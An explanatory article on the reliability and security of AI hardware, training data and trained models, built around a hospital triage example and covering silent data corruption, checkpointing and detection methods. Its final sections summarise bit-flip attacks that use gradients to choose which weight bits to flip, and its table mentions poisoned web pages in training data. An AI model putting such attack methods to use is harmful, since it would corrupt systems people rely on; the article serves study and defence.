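# Safety and security of AI hardware, training data and trained models

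## The parts of an AI system and the ways they can fail

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems in use today get their behaviour from a very large set of numbers, called weights, and only in small part from rules that a programmer wrote. During training, computers use examples to adjust these weights. The resulting model can answer questions, label images or help to steer a car. It can be harmful or useless because the computers calculated wrongly, because the examples were false or someone tampered with them, or because the trained weights produce bad behaviour even though the computers and examples had no faults.

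AI hardware means accelerators, their memory, the links between them and the servers that house them. Accelerators are chips for bulk arithmetic, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Training data is everything a model learns from, including web text, labelled examples, human ratings and text generated by other models. The trained model is the weights and the behaviour they produce when a computer runs them.

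### How training makes a model

The running example is an imaginary hospital. A nurse at the front desk types in each new patient's complaint, age and pulse, and a model returns an urgency score that decides the order of the queue. The model learned general language from web text and then learned triage from the hospital's records, each labeled with the urgency a doctor eventually assigned. The hospital owns no accelerators, so it rents them from a cloud company to train and run the model.

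Training starts from weights that are random numbers. The accelerators take a batch of records, combine them with the current weights by multiplying and adding, and produce a score for each patient. A formula called the loss, L, measures how far those scores lie from the right ones. (With web text, the "right answer" is simply the next word.) Calculus then gives, for every weight w, the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes, and the program moves the weight a small step η in the direction that lowers the loss:

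w(new) = w(old) − η × ∂L/∂w

The program then moves on to the next batch. A large model has billions of weights, and many accelerators share the work, so the program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the state of the run from which training can resume after a crash. When training ends, the weights stay fixed. To run the model for a new patient, the computer loads the weights into memory and does the same multiplications and additions without the correcting step.

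A toy example shows why it is useful to consider hardware, data and model separately. The model has one weight, w, which multiplies one number, x, for how bad the symptoms are. The only training record has x = 2 and a correct score of 3. If w starts at 0.5, the score is 1 and the squared error is 4. The gradient is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8, so with η = 0.05 the weight moves to 0.9. The next step takes it to 1.14, and it eventually settles at 1.5, where the score is 3.

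If a memory cell flips the sign of the finished weight, the patient's score becomes −3. If the memory is fine but a clerk typed 30 instead of 3, every multiplication is correct but the weight settles at 15. If the record and the arithmetic are both correct but the true rule linking symptoms to urgency is x + 1, a patient with x = 10 gets a score of 15 instead of 11. This last error could also be blamed on having too little data, and people disagree about how clearly such cases can be separated.

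### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers had terms for this kind of problem well before modern AI. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three of them, building on committee work that began in 1980. A failure is the event in which the service users receive departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the actual or supposed cause of an error. In the hospital example, a damaged memory cell is a fault, the wrong weight it holds is an error, and the failure occurs when a sick patient gets a low score and waits.

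Not every fault gets that far. A damaged cell that no program uses is dormant, and some errors disappear before anyone could notice them. In the toy model, if the sign flips halfway through training and 0.9 becomes −0.9, the next two steps carry the weight to 0.06 and then to about 0.64, and it still ends at 1.5. A flip after training has no such remedy, since nothing adjusts the weight any more. (A real model offers no guarantee of healing even during training.)

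The chain also repeats at each level, because a component's failure is a fault in the larger system that contains it. When an accelerator gets a multiplication wrong, its failure is a fault in the training run, which may or may not spoil the weights. When the model produces a bad score, its failure is a fault in the triage desk's process, where a nurse may still catch it.

Two details of the 2004 scheme matter more for trained models than for most machines. First, Avižienis and colleagues define failure against what a system is for, so a system that meets its written specification can still fail because the specification was wrong. They concede that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable". This is close to the normal case for trained models, because nobody can write a complete specification of a concept such as "urgent". Second, they separate failures that raise a warning from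 failures that do not. *Robust AI*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine learning systems, starts from the point that ordinary software often fails with a crash or an error message, whereas a model can misclassify a truck as sky and keep running without warning. Hardware can also fail without warning through silent data corruption, in which a chip or memory delivers a wrong result and raises no error signal.

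The words "error", "fault" and "failure" do not always have these meanings in other literatures. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) follows an international standard in which an error can be a human mistake, a fault is the resulting defect in the software, and a failure may follow. That order suits programming, where someone usually did make a mistake, but it fits poorly when a cosmic ray strikes a memory chip, because no human mistake caused the fault.

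Khlaaf also distinguishes random from systematic failures. Hardware parts wear out or suffer interference at rates that engineers can measure, so they can estimate a mean time between failures. Software failures are caused by flaws in the design and recur whenever the same conditions do. A trained model is closer to software in this respect. *Planning for Mistakes*, another textbook chapter, warns against treating a model's mistakes as random merely because its accuracy is given as a percentage, since they may cluster on particular kinds of input or groups of people. A second accelerator protects the hospital if the first breaks down, but a second copy of the same weights will give the same patient the same wrong score.

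### Safety, security, robustness and resilience

Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, whatever the cause. Security is the protection of a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability against people who intend to read its secrets, make unauthorized changes or shut out its rightful users. Khlaaf distinguishes the two by the direction of harm, which runs from the system to its surroundings in safety and from the surroundings to the system in security. One event can involve both. For example, an intruder who alters the triage model's weights breaches its security and thereby endangers patients.

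A system can also be safe without being secure, or the reverse. Suppose the hospital uses a small model to forecast how many bedsheets the laundry should deliver, and keeps it on a server with no password. The system is not secure, because anyone can copy, alter or delete the model, but it is safe, because the worst that can result is a shortage of sheets. The triage model would be secure but not safe if it sat on a well-guarded server, with encrypted weights that no unauthorized person had ever accessed, but ranked women with heart attacks too low because their symptoms differ from those in most of the records.

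AI researchers often use "safety" to mean alignment, the property of pursuing the goals and values of the people a system serves. Khlaaf objects to treating the two as the same. What people want from a system is a requirement, and safety engineering has to ask what harm could follow even from a system that meets its requirements. If the hospital asks for the shortest average wait, a model can achieve it by scheduling many quick cases before one slow and grave one. A defender of alignment could answer that the model was misaligned, because nobody at the hospital valued that outcome. Even if that is right, someone still had to look for the harm, and Khlaaf thinks developers skip this step when they treat good intentions as a safety measure.

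Robustness is the ability to keep performing during a disturbance. Resilience is the broader ability to withstand a disturbance, limit the loss and recover from it. Writers use the two terms loosely. For example, a box in *Robust AI* has "Robust AI" in its heading but defines "Resilient Artificial Intelligence". In *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, Laprie complained that "resilient" had become a buzzword, used mostly as a substitute for "fault tolerant". He called a system robust if it stays dependable despite external faults, and resilient if it stays dependable as its functions, environment or technology change. *Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence* (Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues, 2021) is more explicit about recovery. Combining several definitions from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, it describes a resilient system as one that prepares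 for disruption, keeps its essential functions running (in a degraded state if necessary) and returns to full operation within a time that suits its purpose.

Suppose the cloud company loses power one morning. If a second site takes over and the scores keep coming, the triage system is robust against power cuts. If the scores stop, but the nurses switch to a paper scheme within ten minutes and the model is back by noon, the system is not robust, though the hospital's triage as a whole is fairly resilient. Quantifying that resilience also requires choosing what to measure and for how long.

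### Failure domains

A failure domain is a part of a system within which a fault arises and can, ideally, be contained and repaired. A stricter version of the idea came earlier, in the design of computers that must almost never fail. In *A design approach for ultrareliable real-time systems*, Harper, Alger and Lala (1991) divided redundant equipment into fault-containment regions. Such a region works correctly despite any logical or electrical fault outside it, and a fault inside it cannot make hardware outside it fail. Kopetz (2004) defines a region as a set of subsystems that share a resource that a single fault can affect. Under this definition, two servers on one power supply would count as one region, even if they look independent on the floor plan.

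Cloud companies sell a version of the same idea. AWS's *Use Fault Isolation to Protect Your Workload*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud business, advises customers to spread their data and computing over several locations, so that a failure inside one boundary leaves the components outside it unaffected. (Avižienis and colleagues use "failure domain" in an unrelated sense, for whether the content or the timing of a service is wrong.)

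The division into hardware, training data and trained model does not meet the 1991 standard. The weights are produced from the training data on the hardware, so false records can affect the model too, and how separate the parts remain is debatable. The division does match the repairs quite well. If an accelerator is faulty, the hospital must replace it and resume training from a checkpoint saved before the damage. If records are bad, it must remove them from the training set and train the model again. If the model fails even though the records and the arithmetic were sound, the hospital must change how it trains the model or restrict what it lets the model decide.

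In every cell of the table below the hospital sees the same thing, a patient with a heart attack who waits too long.

| | Accident | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Hardware** | A worn accelerator multiplies wrongly, raises no alarm and returns a low score. | An intruder at the data centre disturbs a server's power supply, and its memory stores wrong values. |
| **Training data** | Clerks had filed many past heart attacks under "indigestion", the complaint the patients came in with. | Someone plants web pages that call chest pain harmless, and the training set picks them up. |
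| **Trained model** | Most past emergencies came by ambulance, so the model gives low scores to people who walk in. | Another patient words a minor complaint in a way that pushes the model's score to the top. |

From the waiting room these six cases look alike, and finding the right cell is most of the work of fixing the problem.

The table's two columns, accident and attack, are a simplification. In 2004, Avižienis and colleagues classified faults from eight viewpoints, including whether a fault is natural or human-made, permanent or temporary, and malicious or not. This gives 256 combinations, of which they judged 31 likely. "Accident" in the table covers every fault without malice, including incompetent work and deliberate bad decisions, such as skipping a test to save money. In the 2004 scheme, an attack is a malicious fault from outside, and it usually needs a vulnerability, which is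 an internal fault that lets the outside one do harm. A fault in the accident column can therefore make an attack possible. The planted web pages work only because the hospital's collection program accepts any page it finds, and nobody designed it that way out of malice.

The table also does not show theft. A person who copies the patient records or the weights breaches confidentiality, even though the copying does not change any scores or delay any patients.

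### Other ways to divide the field

In an earlier paper, *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021) divided the subject differently, naming three overlapping factors that affect reliability: the operating environment, the data and the model. They mentioned lasting and transient hardware failures but largely set them aside, arguing that engineers already have mature methods for testing hardware. They also examined the AI Incident Database, which is built mainly from news reports. They judged that 72 of the 126 incidents it then held concerned reliability, and 29 of those 72 involved deaths or injuries. Typical causes were prediction errors, poor data, bias and adversarial attacks (small changes to an input that make a model's prediction wrong).

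The evidence from news reports supports Hong and colleagues' attention to software, but it can't show that hardware matters little, because the reports cover only failures that somebody noticed and could explain. If a chip error silently shifted a score, it would appear in the news, if at all, as a bad prediction. Hong and colleagues do list the effect of hardware errors on software as an open problem.

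*Robust AI* puts hardware failures in their own category, system-level faults, which is one of its three "pillars". The other two are input-level attacks and environmental shifts, in which the world drifts away from the training data. Software bugs can affect all three. The scheme groups poisoned training data with inputs that fool a trained model, because an adversary is behind both. As a result, honest mistakes in the data don't clearly fit any category, and a quiz question in the chapter gives "data preprocessing errors" as the option that is not one of its categories. An earlier edition used different main categories, including human errors.

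*Into the next generation of digital protection* (Noam, 2025) sorts failures only by cause: breakdowns, natural disasters, human error, software defects and outside attacks. This is useful for investigating an outage afterwards, but less useful for deciding which part to inspect or replace. For that decision, it works better to sort failures by where in the system they occur, and to treat whether they were accidents or attacks as a separate question.

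### What hardware, data and model leave out

The division by location also leaves out some failures, including some of Noam's cases. The security company CrowdStrike sent out an update with a logic error that its testing had missed, which crashed Windows computers around the world. Delta Air Lines had to reset more than 40,000 servers by hand and lost about $500 million. The fault was in the update, not in a chip, training data or a model. The hospital depends on the same kind of software stack: operating systems, drivers for the accelerators, the framework that runs the training, and the program that passes each patient's details to the model. A bug in any of these can ruin a score.

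Live inputs, the data that arrive after training, are another omission. Eigner and colleagues point out that malformed data can push a program into a state its designers never intended. This can happen without an attacker, because programs differ slightly in how they read even common file formats. Inputs can also be well-formed but new, as when an unfamiliar virus reaches the city and the old records are no longer a good guide. A record so garbled that it crashes the intake program is a software failure, while a low score for a readable record of a new illness belongs in the table's bottom row.

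Many models also use tools, which are other programs they can call. If a hospital lets its model look up drug interactions in an outside database and the database is out of date, the model can give bad advice even if its weights are sound.

Operators can also cause failures. Laprie lists mistakes in input and in configuration among the faults that arise when people use a system, and he expected configuration faults to grow in importance. A nurse may type 7 for 70, or an administrator may set the threshold for "urgent" too high. People can also prolong a failure that began elsewhere. When a data centre that served Cloudflare, a large web-services company, lost power in 2023, a decision during the recovery let too many services restart at once, which brought down other systems. But operators catch errors too. A nurse who moves a grey, sweating man with a low score to the front of the queue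 keeps an error in the model's output from becoming a failure of the hospital.

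## Hardware faults that happen without an attacker

Hardware is safe if it either computes correctly or stops and raises an alarm. The definition allows for stopping because every chip breaks eventually, and a breakdown that everybody notices usually does little harm. If a rented accelerator dies during training, the hospital has to wait and loses the work done since the last checkpoint. With silent data corruption, it can lose the whole model, because nobody has a reason to look for errors.

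*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often a damaged chip silently corrupts data. The team simulated a data-centre GPU at the level of its logic gates, fixed one signal at a time permanently at 0 or 1, and ran 63 small test programs on the damaged design. Many faults had no effect. Among the cases with an effect, about 28,000 ended in a hang or an error that the chip reported, and about 25,000, nearly half, ended in silent data corruption. The team picked fault sites that its test programs could reach, so the ratio applies to one design under those tests and does not predict the rate in a real data centre.

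Faults also differ in how long they last. A transient fault strikes once and leaves the circuit intact, as when a particle from cosmic radiation flips a bit. A permanent fault is lasting damage, such as a wire stuck at 1. An intermittent fault is lasting damage that shows only under some conditions: an aged transistor may switch too slowly when the chip is hot and keep up the rest of the time. Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, trace lasting damage to defects that factory tests missed, weak structures that give way early in a chip's life, and wear. The terms are not uniform. Meta, in an engineering post on the reliability of its AI hardware, files crashes that depend on load or overheating under "transient". Any of these faults can be loud or silent. (An attacker can flip bits on purpose too, but none of the faults below needs one.)

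### Loud failures in large clusters

The best-known record of failures that interrupt AI training comes from Llama 3, a language model with 405 billion weights that Meta trained on 16,384 GPUs. Tom's Hardware reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. The published breakdown lists 148 of them, or 30.1 percent, as caused by faulty GPUs, but 148 is 35.3 percent of 419. The total seems right, because the six interruptions that Meta attributed to silent data corruption match the published 1.4 percent. One of the two GPU figures is presumably a mistake, so the record supports only a rough estimate that faulty GPUs caused about a third of the interruptions.

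Meta's newer cluster, Prometheus in New Albany, Ohio, was at first interrupted far more often. Exame's *Com nome de titã grego, supercomputador da Meta quer fazer 1 milhão* (2026) reports that Meta described the cluster publicly on 19 October 2026, when it held hundreds of thousands of GPUs and was growing toward about a million. ServerNews, citing The Register's report of Meta's account, gives an early rate of about 1,000 interruptions a day per 8,000 accelerators, falling to about 11 a year later. An interruption here is almost any fault that forces the training program to stop and return to its last checkpoint, not necessarily a chip failure.

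The Llama 3 record comes to about 3.8 interruptions a day per 8,000 GPUs. Prometheus still has nearly three times that rate, even after a 99 percent reduction. The two counts may not cover the same events, but the design of the machines could also explain some of the difference. In the earlier generation, fast links joined GPUs in groups of eight. Prometheus joins them in groups of 72, so one failed GPU could stop the work of the whole group. Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus* lists 5,184 signal connections in each group.

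Meta runs 64 of the 72 accelerators and keeps the other eight powered up in reserve, so that a spare can take over at once. This leaves a ninth of the accelerators idle, and the training program still has to stop, though for a shorter time. Meta also trains several copies of the model side by side on different data. If a fault hits one copy, the others continue and repeat the lost step, so each copy is almost a separate failure domain. ServerNews reports that, with these measures, more than 85 percent of computing was useful during the main training of Meta's Muse Wonder model. The next target is two interruptions a day per 8,000 accelerators.

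### Cluster size and the price of checkpoints

The interruptions in these records follow largely from the number of parts. Suppose that each GPU, together with its share of cables and power supplies, fails on average once every m hours, independently of the others, and that any single failure stops the job. Then N GPUs produce N/m failures an hour, and the mean time to failure of the whole cluster, M, is

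M = m / N

If the failure of any one node counts as a failure of the cluster, doubling the number of nodes halves the time between failures, even when each node is as reliable as before. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), a study of Meta's own machines, uses a more elaborate model, but Lockwood writes in his notes on the paper that it amounts to the same assumption, with nodes connected in series. *Fault-tolerant training*, by the cloud company Nebius, quotes the study's mean time to failure as 7.9 hours at 1,024 GPUs, 1.8 hours at 16,384 and 14 minutes at 131,072.

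The last two figures fit the formula, since eight times as many GPUs should fail after an eighth of 1.8 hours, which is 13.5 minutes. The first figure does not fit, because a job with 16 times as many GPUs as 1,024 should fail after half an hour, not 1.8 hours. So m is not constant, and jobs of different sizes can have different failure rates per GPU. Llama 3 ran longer than either figure, with about 3.1 hours between interruptions on 16,384 GPUs, or some 50,000 GPU-hours per interruption. At that rate, the hospital would wait almost nine months for its first interruption if it rented eight GPUs, so it could reasonably save a checkpoint once a day.

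A large cluster has to choose the interval with more care. Saving too often wastes time on saving, and saving too rarely means repeating a lot of work after each failure. Let C be the time a save takes and τ the working time between saves. Saving costs a fraction C/τ of the working time. A failure strikes on average halfway through an interval and destroys τ/2 of work, and it does so once every M, so the expected loss is τ/(2M). The total overhead is

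C/τ + τ/(2M)

The total is smallest where its derivative with respect to τ, −C/τ² + 1/(2M), is zero. This gives the rule that John Young published in 1974:

τ = √(2CM)

If a save takes 60 seconds and the mean time to failure is 1.8 hours, or 6,480 seconds, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 60 × 6,480) ≈ 882 seconds, just under 15 minutes. The overhead is then about 14 percent, split evenly between saving and repeating lost work. Restarts of five minutes each would add another 4.6 percent.

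The same formula gives a save every 5.3 minutes and an overhead of 38 percent for the largest cluster, which has a 14-minute mean time to failure. The formula is only approximate, and it is less accurate when saves take up a noticeable part of the time between failures, as they do here. If a save took one second instead of 60, the overhead would fall to about 5 percent. Quick saves and restarts can therefore make a large cluster workable even if its parts break just as often.

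These calculations assume that someone notices the failure. If a GPU has been corrupting the weights undetected, every checkpoint saved since the corruption began contains the damage, and restoring the latest one does not remove it.

### What one wrong bit does

The harm from a silent error depends first on which bit it hits. Many models train in a 16-bit format called bfloat16 ("brain floating point"), which stores a number as one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. The exponent sets the scale as a power of two, and the fraction gives the digits. The table shows how flipping a single bit changes a weight of 0.5.

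| Bit that flips | Sign, exponent, fraction | Value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 01111110 0000000 | 0.5 |
| sign | 1 01111110 0000000 | −0.5 |
| highest exponent bit | 0 11111110 0000000 | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| lowest exponent bit | 0 01111111 0000000 | 1 |
| lowest fraction bit | 0 01111110 0000001 | about 0.504 |

A change from 0.5 to 0.504 would probably have no noticeable effect on training. A weight of 10³⁸ soon produces results too large for the format, which are recorded as infinity. Further steps turn infinities into NaN ("not a number"), the code for results with no meaning, such as infinity minus infinity. Anything computed from a NaN is usually NaN as well, so a single one can spread through the whole cluster and halt it, which at least makes the failure easy to notice.

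The direction of the flip also matters. Changing exponent bit j from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2^(2^j), and changing it from 1 to 0 divides the number by the same factor. A weight of 4 has a 1 as its highest exponent bit, so flipping that bit to 0 leaves about 10⁻³⁸, which is effectively zero. Small numbers, including most gradients, are therefore more likely to become huge.

Real faults often change more than one bit. Tung and colleagues collected about 600 million wrong values from their simulated GPU. Slightly more than half were zeros, mostly because damaged control circuits had prevented a calculation from running. Infinities and NaNs made up 1.01 percent. The remaining 48 percent were wrong but ordinary-looking numbers, and fewer than 40 percent of those differed from the right value in a single bit, whereas earlier reports on ordinary processors had found 72 to 98 percent. Flips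 were also rarer in the exponent than in the fraction, so the most dramatic line of the table is the least typical. A program that checks only for infinities and NaNs will miss nearly all of these wrong values.

### Which errors fade and which leave damage

Later training steps can correct only a limited subset of silent errors, according to Meta's post. In the toy model of the triage desk, a flipped sign halfway through training did no harm because later steps pulled the weight back. Many engineers expect the same of large models, because training is already noisy and billions of correct updates should outweigh a few bad ones.

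In the most realistic test, Ma, Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025) trained language models on faulty servers from a production fleet. Tyagi and colleagues report that the test used 30 servers and 4,500 training steps. According to the summary in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026), the faults altered gradients and weights without triggering an alarm and led the models to different solutions, and some runs that adapted an existing model to a new task showed sudden jumps in the loss. Experimenters can't choose where or when real faults occur, so it is hard to tell which ones did the harm.

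Tyagi and colleagues went for control instead. They damaged the circuit design of NVIDIA's H100 GPU in simulation, recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output, and replayed the ones that the chip's own protection had missed inside 7,664 complete training runs. The models were two small versions of GPT-2, with 124 and 355 million weights. In every run one GPU out of 16 had a lasting fault, which struck anywhere from one step in a thousand to every step. The team then compared the final perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, with that of a fault-free run. For the smaller model the outcomes varied with the number format:

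| Format | Perplexity within 1% of normal | Finished, but changed | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16 bits, five for the exponent) | about 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 (bfloat16) | about 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | about 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Most training runs withstood the faults, and faults in at most 1 percent of steps left perplexity unchanged in all three number formats. With FP16 and a fault in every step, the median perplexity was 28.58, compared with 28.54 without faults, but one run in twenty ended at 192 or higher. Faults that began early in training did more damage than faults that began later.

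Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient format because nearly all the FP8 runs that survive are undamaged. FP8 runs also crash most often. Whether FP8 is better depends on which failure matters more. By the definition of safe hardware, a crash is preferable because operators can see that something is wrong, whereas an FP16 run that finishes with a bad model gives them no warning.

The loss curve, which engineers watch during training, was a poor guide to whether faults had damaged the model. In some runs the loss stayed normal while the weights drifted steadily away from those of the fault-free run. Models from these runs, and models whose loss had jumped and then recovered, had nearly normal perplexity but scored lower on two tests of language understanding.

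Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, tested where in a model an error has a lasting effect. During 1 percent of the training steps of two models, with 135 and 124 million weights, they corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time by flipping four random bits in each. For each location, they recorded the largest jump in the loss and the difference in loss that remained at the end of training. Ranking the locations by largest jump gave almost the reverse order of ranking them by remaining difference.

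The explanation lies in attention, the step in which a language model calculates how much each earlier word matters for the current one. The program compares a query for the current word with a key for each earlier word; the better the match, the more of that earlier word's content, its value, goes into the result. Errors in the values, and in the layers after attention, made the loss jump, but the effect faded over the following steps. Errors in the queries and keys hardly changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end. A function called softmax turns the matching scores into shares between 0 and 1, so even an extreme score can't produce an extreme output. It only makes the model use content from the wrong words, and the weights then adjust to that mistake.

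These experiments concern the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions. In the backward pass, which computes the gradients, Xia and colleagues found that errors did lasting damage almost wherever they struck. Tyagi and colleagues found an exception. Errors in the final gradients for the weights did little harm, because the cluster averages those gradients over all GPUs and the training program smooths them over several steps. Errors in the gradients that pass from layer to layer reach the rest of the calculation undiluted. (Averaging has its limits: a sixteenth of 10³⁸ is still enormous.)

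Altenbernd and colleagues reached a different result for the forward pass than Xia and colleagues. They flipped bits inside the matrix multiplications of a single GPU while it trained a model with 60 million weights, and found that measurable increases in the final loss came almost exclusively from flips in the backward pass. The disagreement may be partly due to how each group measured damage. Altenbernd and colleagues compared it with the spread between runs with different random starting points, about 0.006 in the loss. Xia and colleagues repeated the same run without faults and got final losses that differed by less than 0.0005, so they could detect much smaller effects. The errors in Xia and colleagues' study were also far heavier. Even where Altenbernd and colleagues saw no change in the loss, the weights had moved away from those of the fault-free run.

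All of these models are far smaller than those in commercial use, and the results depend on how realistic the injected errors are. Flipping four random bits out of 16 changes the highest exponent bit a quarter of the time, but the gate-level results suggest that real faults mostly leave the exponent unchanged. Tyagi and colleagues avoided that problem by using simulated circuit faults, but they gave more weight to single-bit flips. Tung and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, found that single-bit flips were the minority. It seems safe to conclude that the effects of rare errors usually fade, and that a normal loss curve doesn't prove that they have. How often lasting damage occurs on a real cluster is still unknown.

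### Catching errors that raise no alarm

The oldest protection is error-correcting memory, which stores extra check bits with each word of data. Each check bit records whether a chosen group of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. In a textbook version with seven bits, the check bits occupy positions 1, 2 and 4, and the groups are chosen so that the positions of the failing checks add up to the position of the flipped bit. If checks 1 and 4 fail, bit 5 has flipped, and the memory flips it back. One more check over the whole word reveals when two bits have flipped, so the memory can report the error but not correct it. If three bits flip, the memory mistakes them for a single flip and changes a bit that was correct. For example, if bits 1, 2 and 4 all flip, the checks point to bit 7, and the memory flips that bit too.

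A larger gap is that error-correcting memory protects only the data it stores. If an arithmetic circuit produces a wrong product, the memory stores that product as if it were correct. Altenbernd and colleagues add that some communication paths also lack error correction. Tung and colleagues simulated a GPU with error-correcting memory and caches, and 25,000 cases of silent corruption still got past them.

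The obvious way to check arithmetic is to repeat it, but doing every calculation twice doubles the computation, and doing it three times, so that two matching results can override a wrong one, triples it. Xia and colleagues therefore repeat only the calculation of the queries and keys, where errors are both lasting and hard to detect. The GPU computes them twice and compares short fingerprints of the two results. This catches a transient fault, which is unlikely to occur twice in the same way, but it can miss a permanent one, because a circuit with a wire stuck at 1 may produce the same error both times.

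Repeating the work on a different machine would expose the stuck wire, but two healthy machines can also give different results if they add numbers in a different order, because of rounding. In bfloat16, the next number after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which the format can't hold, so the result rounds to 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again. But adding the two ones first and then adding 2 to 256 gives 258. GPUs split long sums among many circuits, and the order of addition can change with the type of chip, the software version or the number of machines.

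An engineer can force every machine to perform operations in the same order, which usually slows the work, or can accept small differences in the results, which makes small errors harder to detect. Whole training runs have the same problem. Tyagi and colleagues found that perplexity varied by up to 1 percent between runs without any faults, so they could not count a smaller change as damage. Meta describes a compromise in which spare machines repeat randomly chosen training steps and the run halts if the results differ, but it concedes that this requires major changes to the training program and a lot of extra equipment.

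Checksums on matrix products are cheaper than repetition. Most of a model's arithmetic consists of multiplying tables of numbers, and the sums of the rows and columns of a product can be worked out in advance. Take this small product:

| A | B | A × B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 2 | 5 6 | 19 22 |
| 3 4 | 7 8 | 43 50 |

The columns of A add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying that pair by B gives 62 and 72, which are the column sums of the correct product. If a fault turns the 50 in the product into 54, the second column adds up to 76 instead of 72. A similar check on the rows shows that the error is in the second row, so the program can find the wrong number and subtract the extra 4.

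The checksum method works only for operations that preserve sums, which softmax does not. It must also tolerate small differences caused by rounding. Altenbernd and colleagues report that when Ma's team tried such checksums on the faulty servers, the checksums missed most of the errors, which suggests that the faults lay outside the matrix circuits. The trial covered only one fleet, but it was the only one among these studies to use hardware that was actually faulty.

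Another approach is to watch the training run for symptoms of faults. The simplest check skips a step if the loss is NaN or infinity. In experiments by Tyagi and colleagues, this saved many runs that would otherwise have crashed, though some FP16 runs still finished with perplexity up to about 600 percent above normal. Xia and colleagues use a finer check that compares how much signals grow from layer to layer on different GPUs. On a model with a billion weights, it caught 41 of 48 errors that affected 100,000 numbers at once, but only 17 of 48 that affected ten. These symptoms are also ambiguous, because a jump in the loss can come from the model or the data as easily as from a chip.

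For the backward pass, Xia and colleagues try to make errors harmless rather than detect them. A gradient of about a millionth has an exponent in which the bit worth 16 is 0, so flipping that bit makes the gradient 65,536 times larger. They multiply all gradients by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass and divide by the same factor afterwards. In the scaled gradient, the bit is already 1, so a flip shrinks the number. Combined with the query and key check and the growth monitor, this scaling kept two models with 0.6 and 1 billion weights close to a fault-free run, despite frequent faults that made unprotected training break down. The combined protection slowed training by 1.65 to 6.76 percent. These results cover only transient faults.

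The remaining option is to test the chips themselves. Meta runs a set of tests called Fleetscanner whenever a machine is down for maintenance, which covers the fleet every 45 to 60 days. A fault that appears just after a Fleetscanner test could therefore last for 54 days, the length of the Llama 3 record. Another set, Ripple, runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds between normal work and covers the fleet in days. A third tool, Hardware Sentinel, looks for processor cores on which programs misbehave unusually often, without running any tests. According to Meta, it outperforms the testing methods by 41 percent.

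Tests also can't cover every case. Two 32-bit inputs to one multiplication allow 2⁶⁴ combinations, and a chip running a billion per second would need nearly 600 years to test them all. Even then, a chip that passes when cool may fail when hot or after a few more months of wear.

Meta estimates that silent corruption occurs at a rate of about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the radiation-induced bit flips that engineers used to worry about. At that rate, a cluster of 16,384 GPUs should contain about 16 affected ones. If faults occur independently, the chance that it contains none is less than one in ten million. The hospital renting eight GPUs would have about a 0.8 percent chance of getting a bad one. Some bad devices may err only on rare inputs, so not every one will necessarily ruin a run. The six interruptions in the Llama 3 record are consistent with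 Meta's estimate because they include only the corruption that somebody traced.

Tracing the fault is slow. After a NaN reveals a problem, Meta's engineers rerun a short stretch of training on smaller and smaller parts of the cluster until they find the faulty machine. If the fault appeared in every test of the hardware containing it, 14 halvings would be enough to isolate one GPU among 16,384. But an intermittent fault may not appear when the half containing it is tested, and the search then continues in the wrong half.

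## Attacks on the chips and memory that run AI

The failure rates that engineers measure for a chip do not limit what an attacker can do to it. Cosmic rays flip bits at random, whereas an attacker looks for the bit that does the most harm. An attacker who has learned to cause an error can also repeat it within hours, even if it would occur by chance only once in a million hours.

### Chosen bits and random bits

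In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) simulated the effects of flipping random and chosen bits in the weights of ResNet-18, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They stored the weights as 8-bit whole numbers, about 93 million bits in all. Flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by less than 1 percent, while flipping 13 chosen bits lowered it from 69.8 percent to 0.1 percent, no better than guessing.

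The search for the 13 bits uses gradients to find changes that raise the loss, the reverse of training. In each layer, the program picks the bit with the steepest gradient, flips it, records the loss and flips it back. It then makes the most damaging of these flips permanent and repeats the process on the altered network. The attacker needs a copy of the weights and a few hundred sample images, but not their labels, because the network's own answers before the attack can be used instead.

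Random bit flips do little harm to 8-bit integer weights because the format limits how far a flip can move a weight. The highest bit counts for −128 and the others for 64 down to 1. Flipping the highest bit of a weight stored as 5 gives −123, and no flip can take a weight outside the range from −128 to 127. Floating-point weights have a much wider range, and Rakin and colleagues found that flipping the highest exponent bit of one randomly picked weight could ruin the floating-point version of ResNet-18. A random flip in a 32-bit weight has a 1 in 32 chance of hitting that bit, so random flips in this format can do nearly as much damage as carefully chosen ones.

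Real attackers can flip only certain bits in memory. *DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) adds this limit to the search for damaging bit flips. Its program starts with a map of the memory cells that will flip on the machine under attack and the direction in which each one flips. It skips any bit that can't be placed in a cell that flips in the needed direction, however damaging the flip would be.

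### Rowhammer on graphics cards

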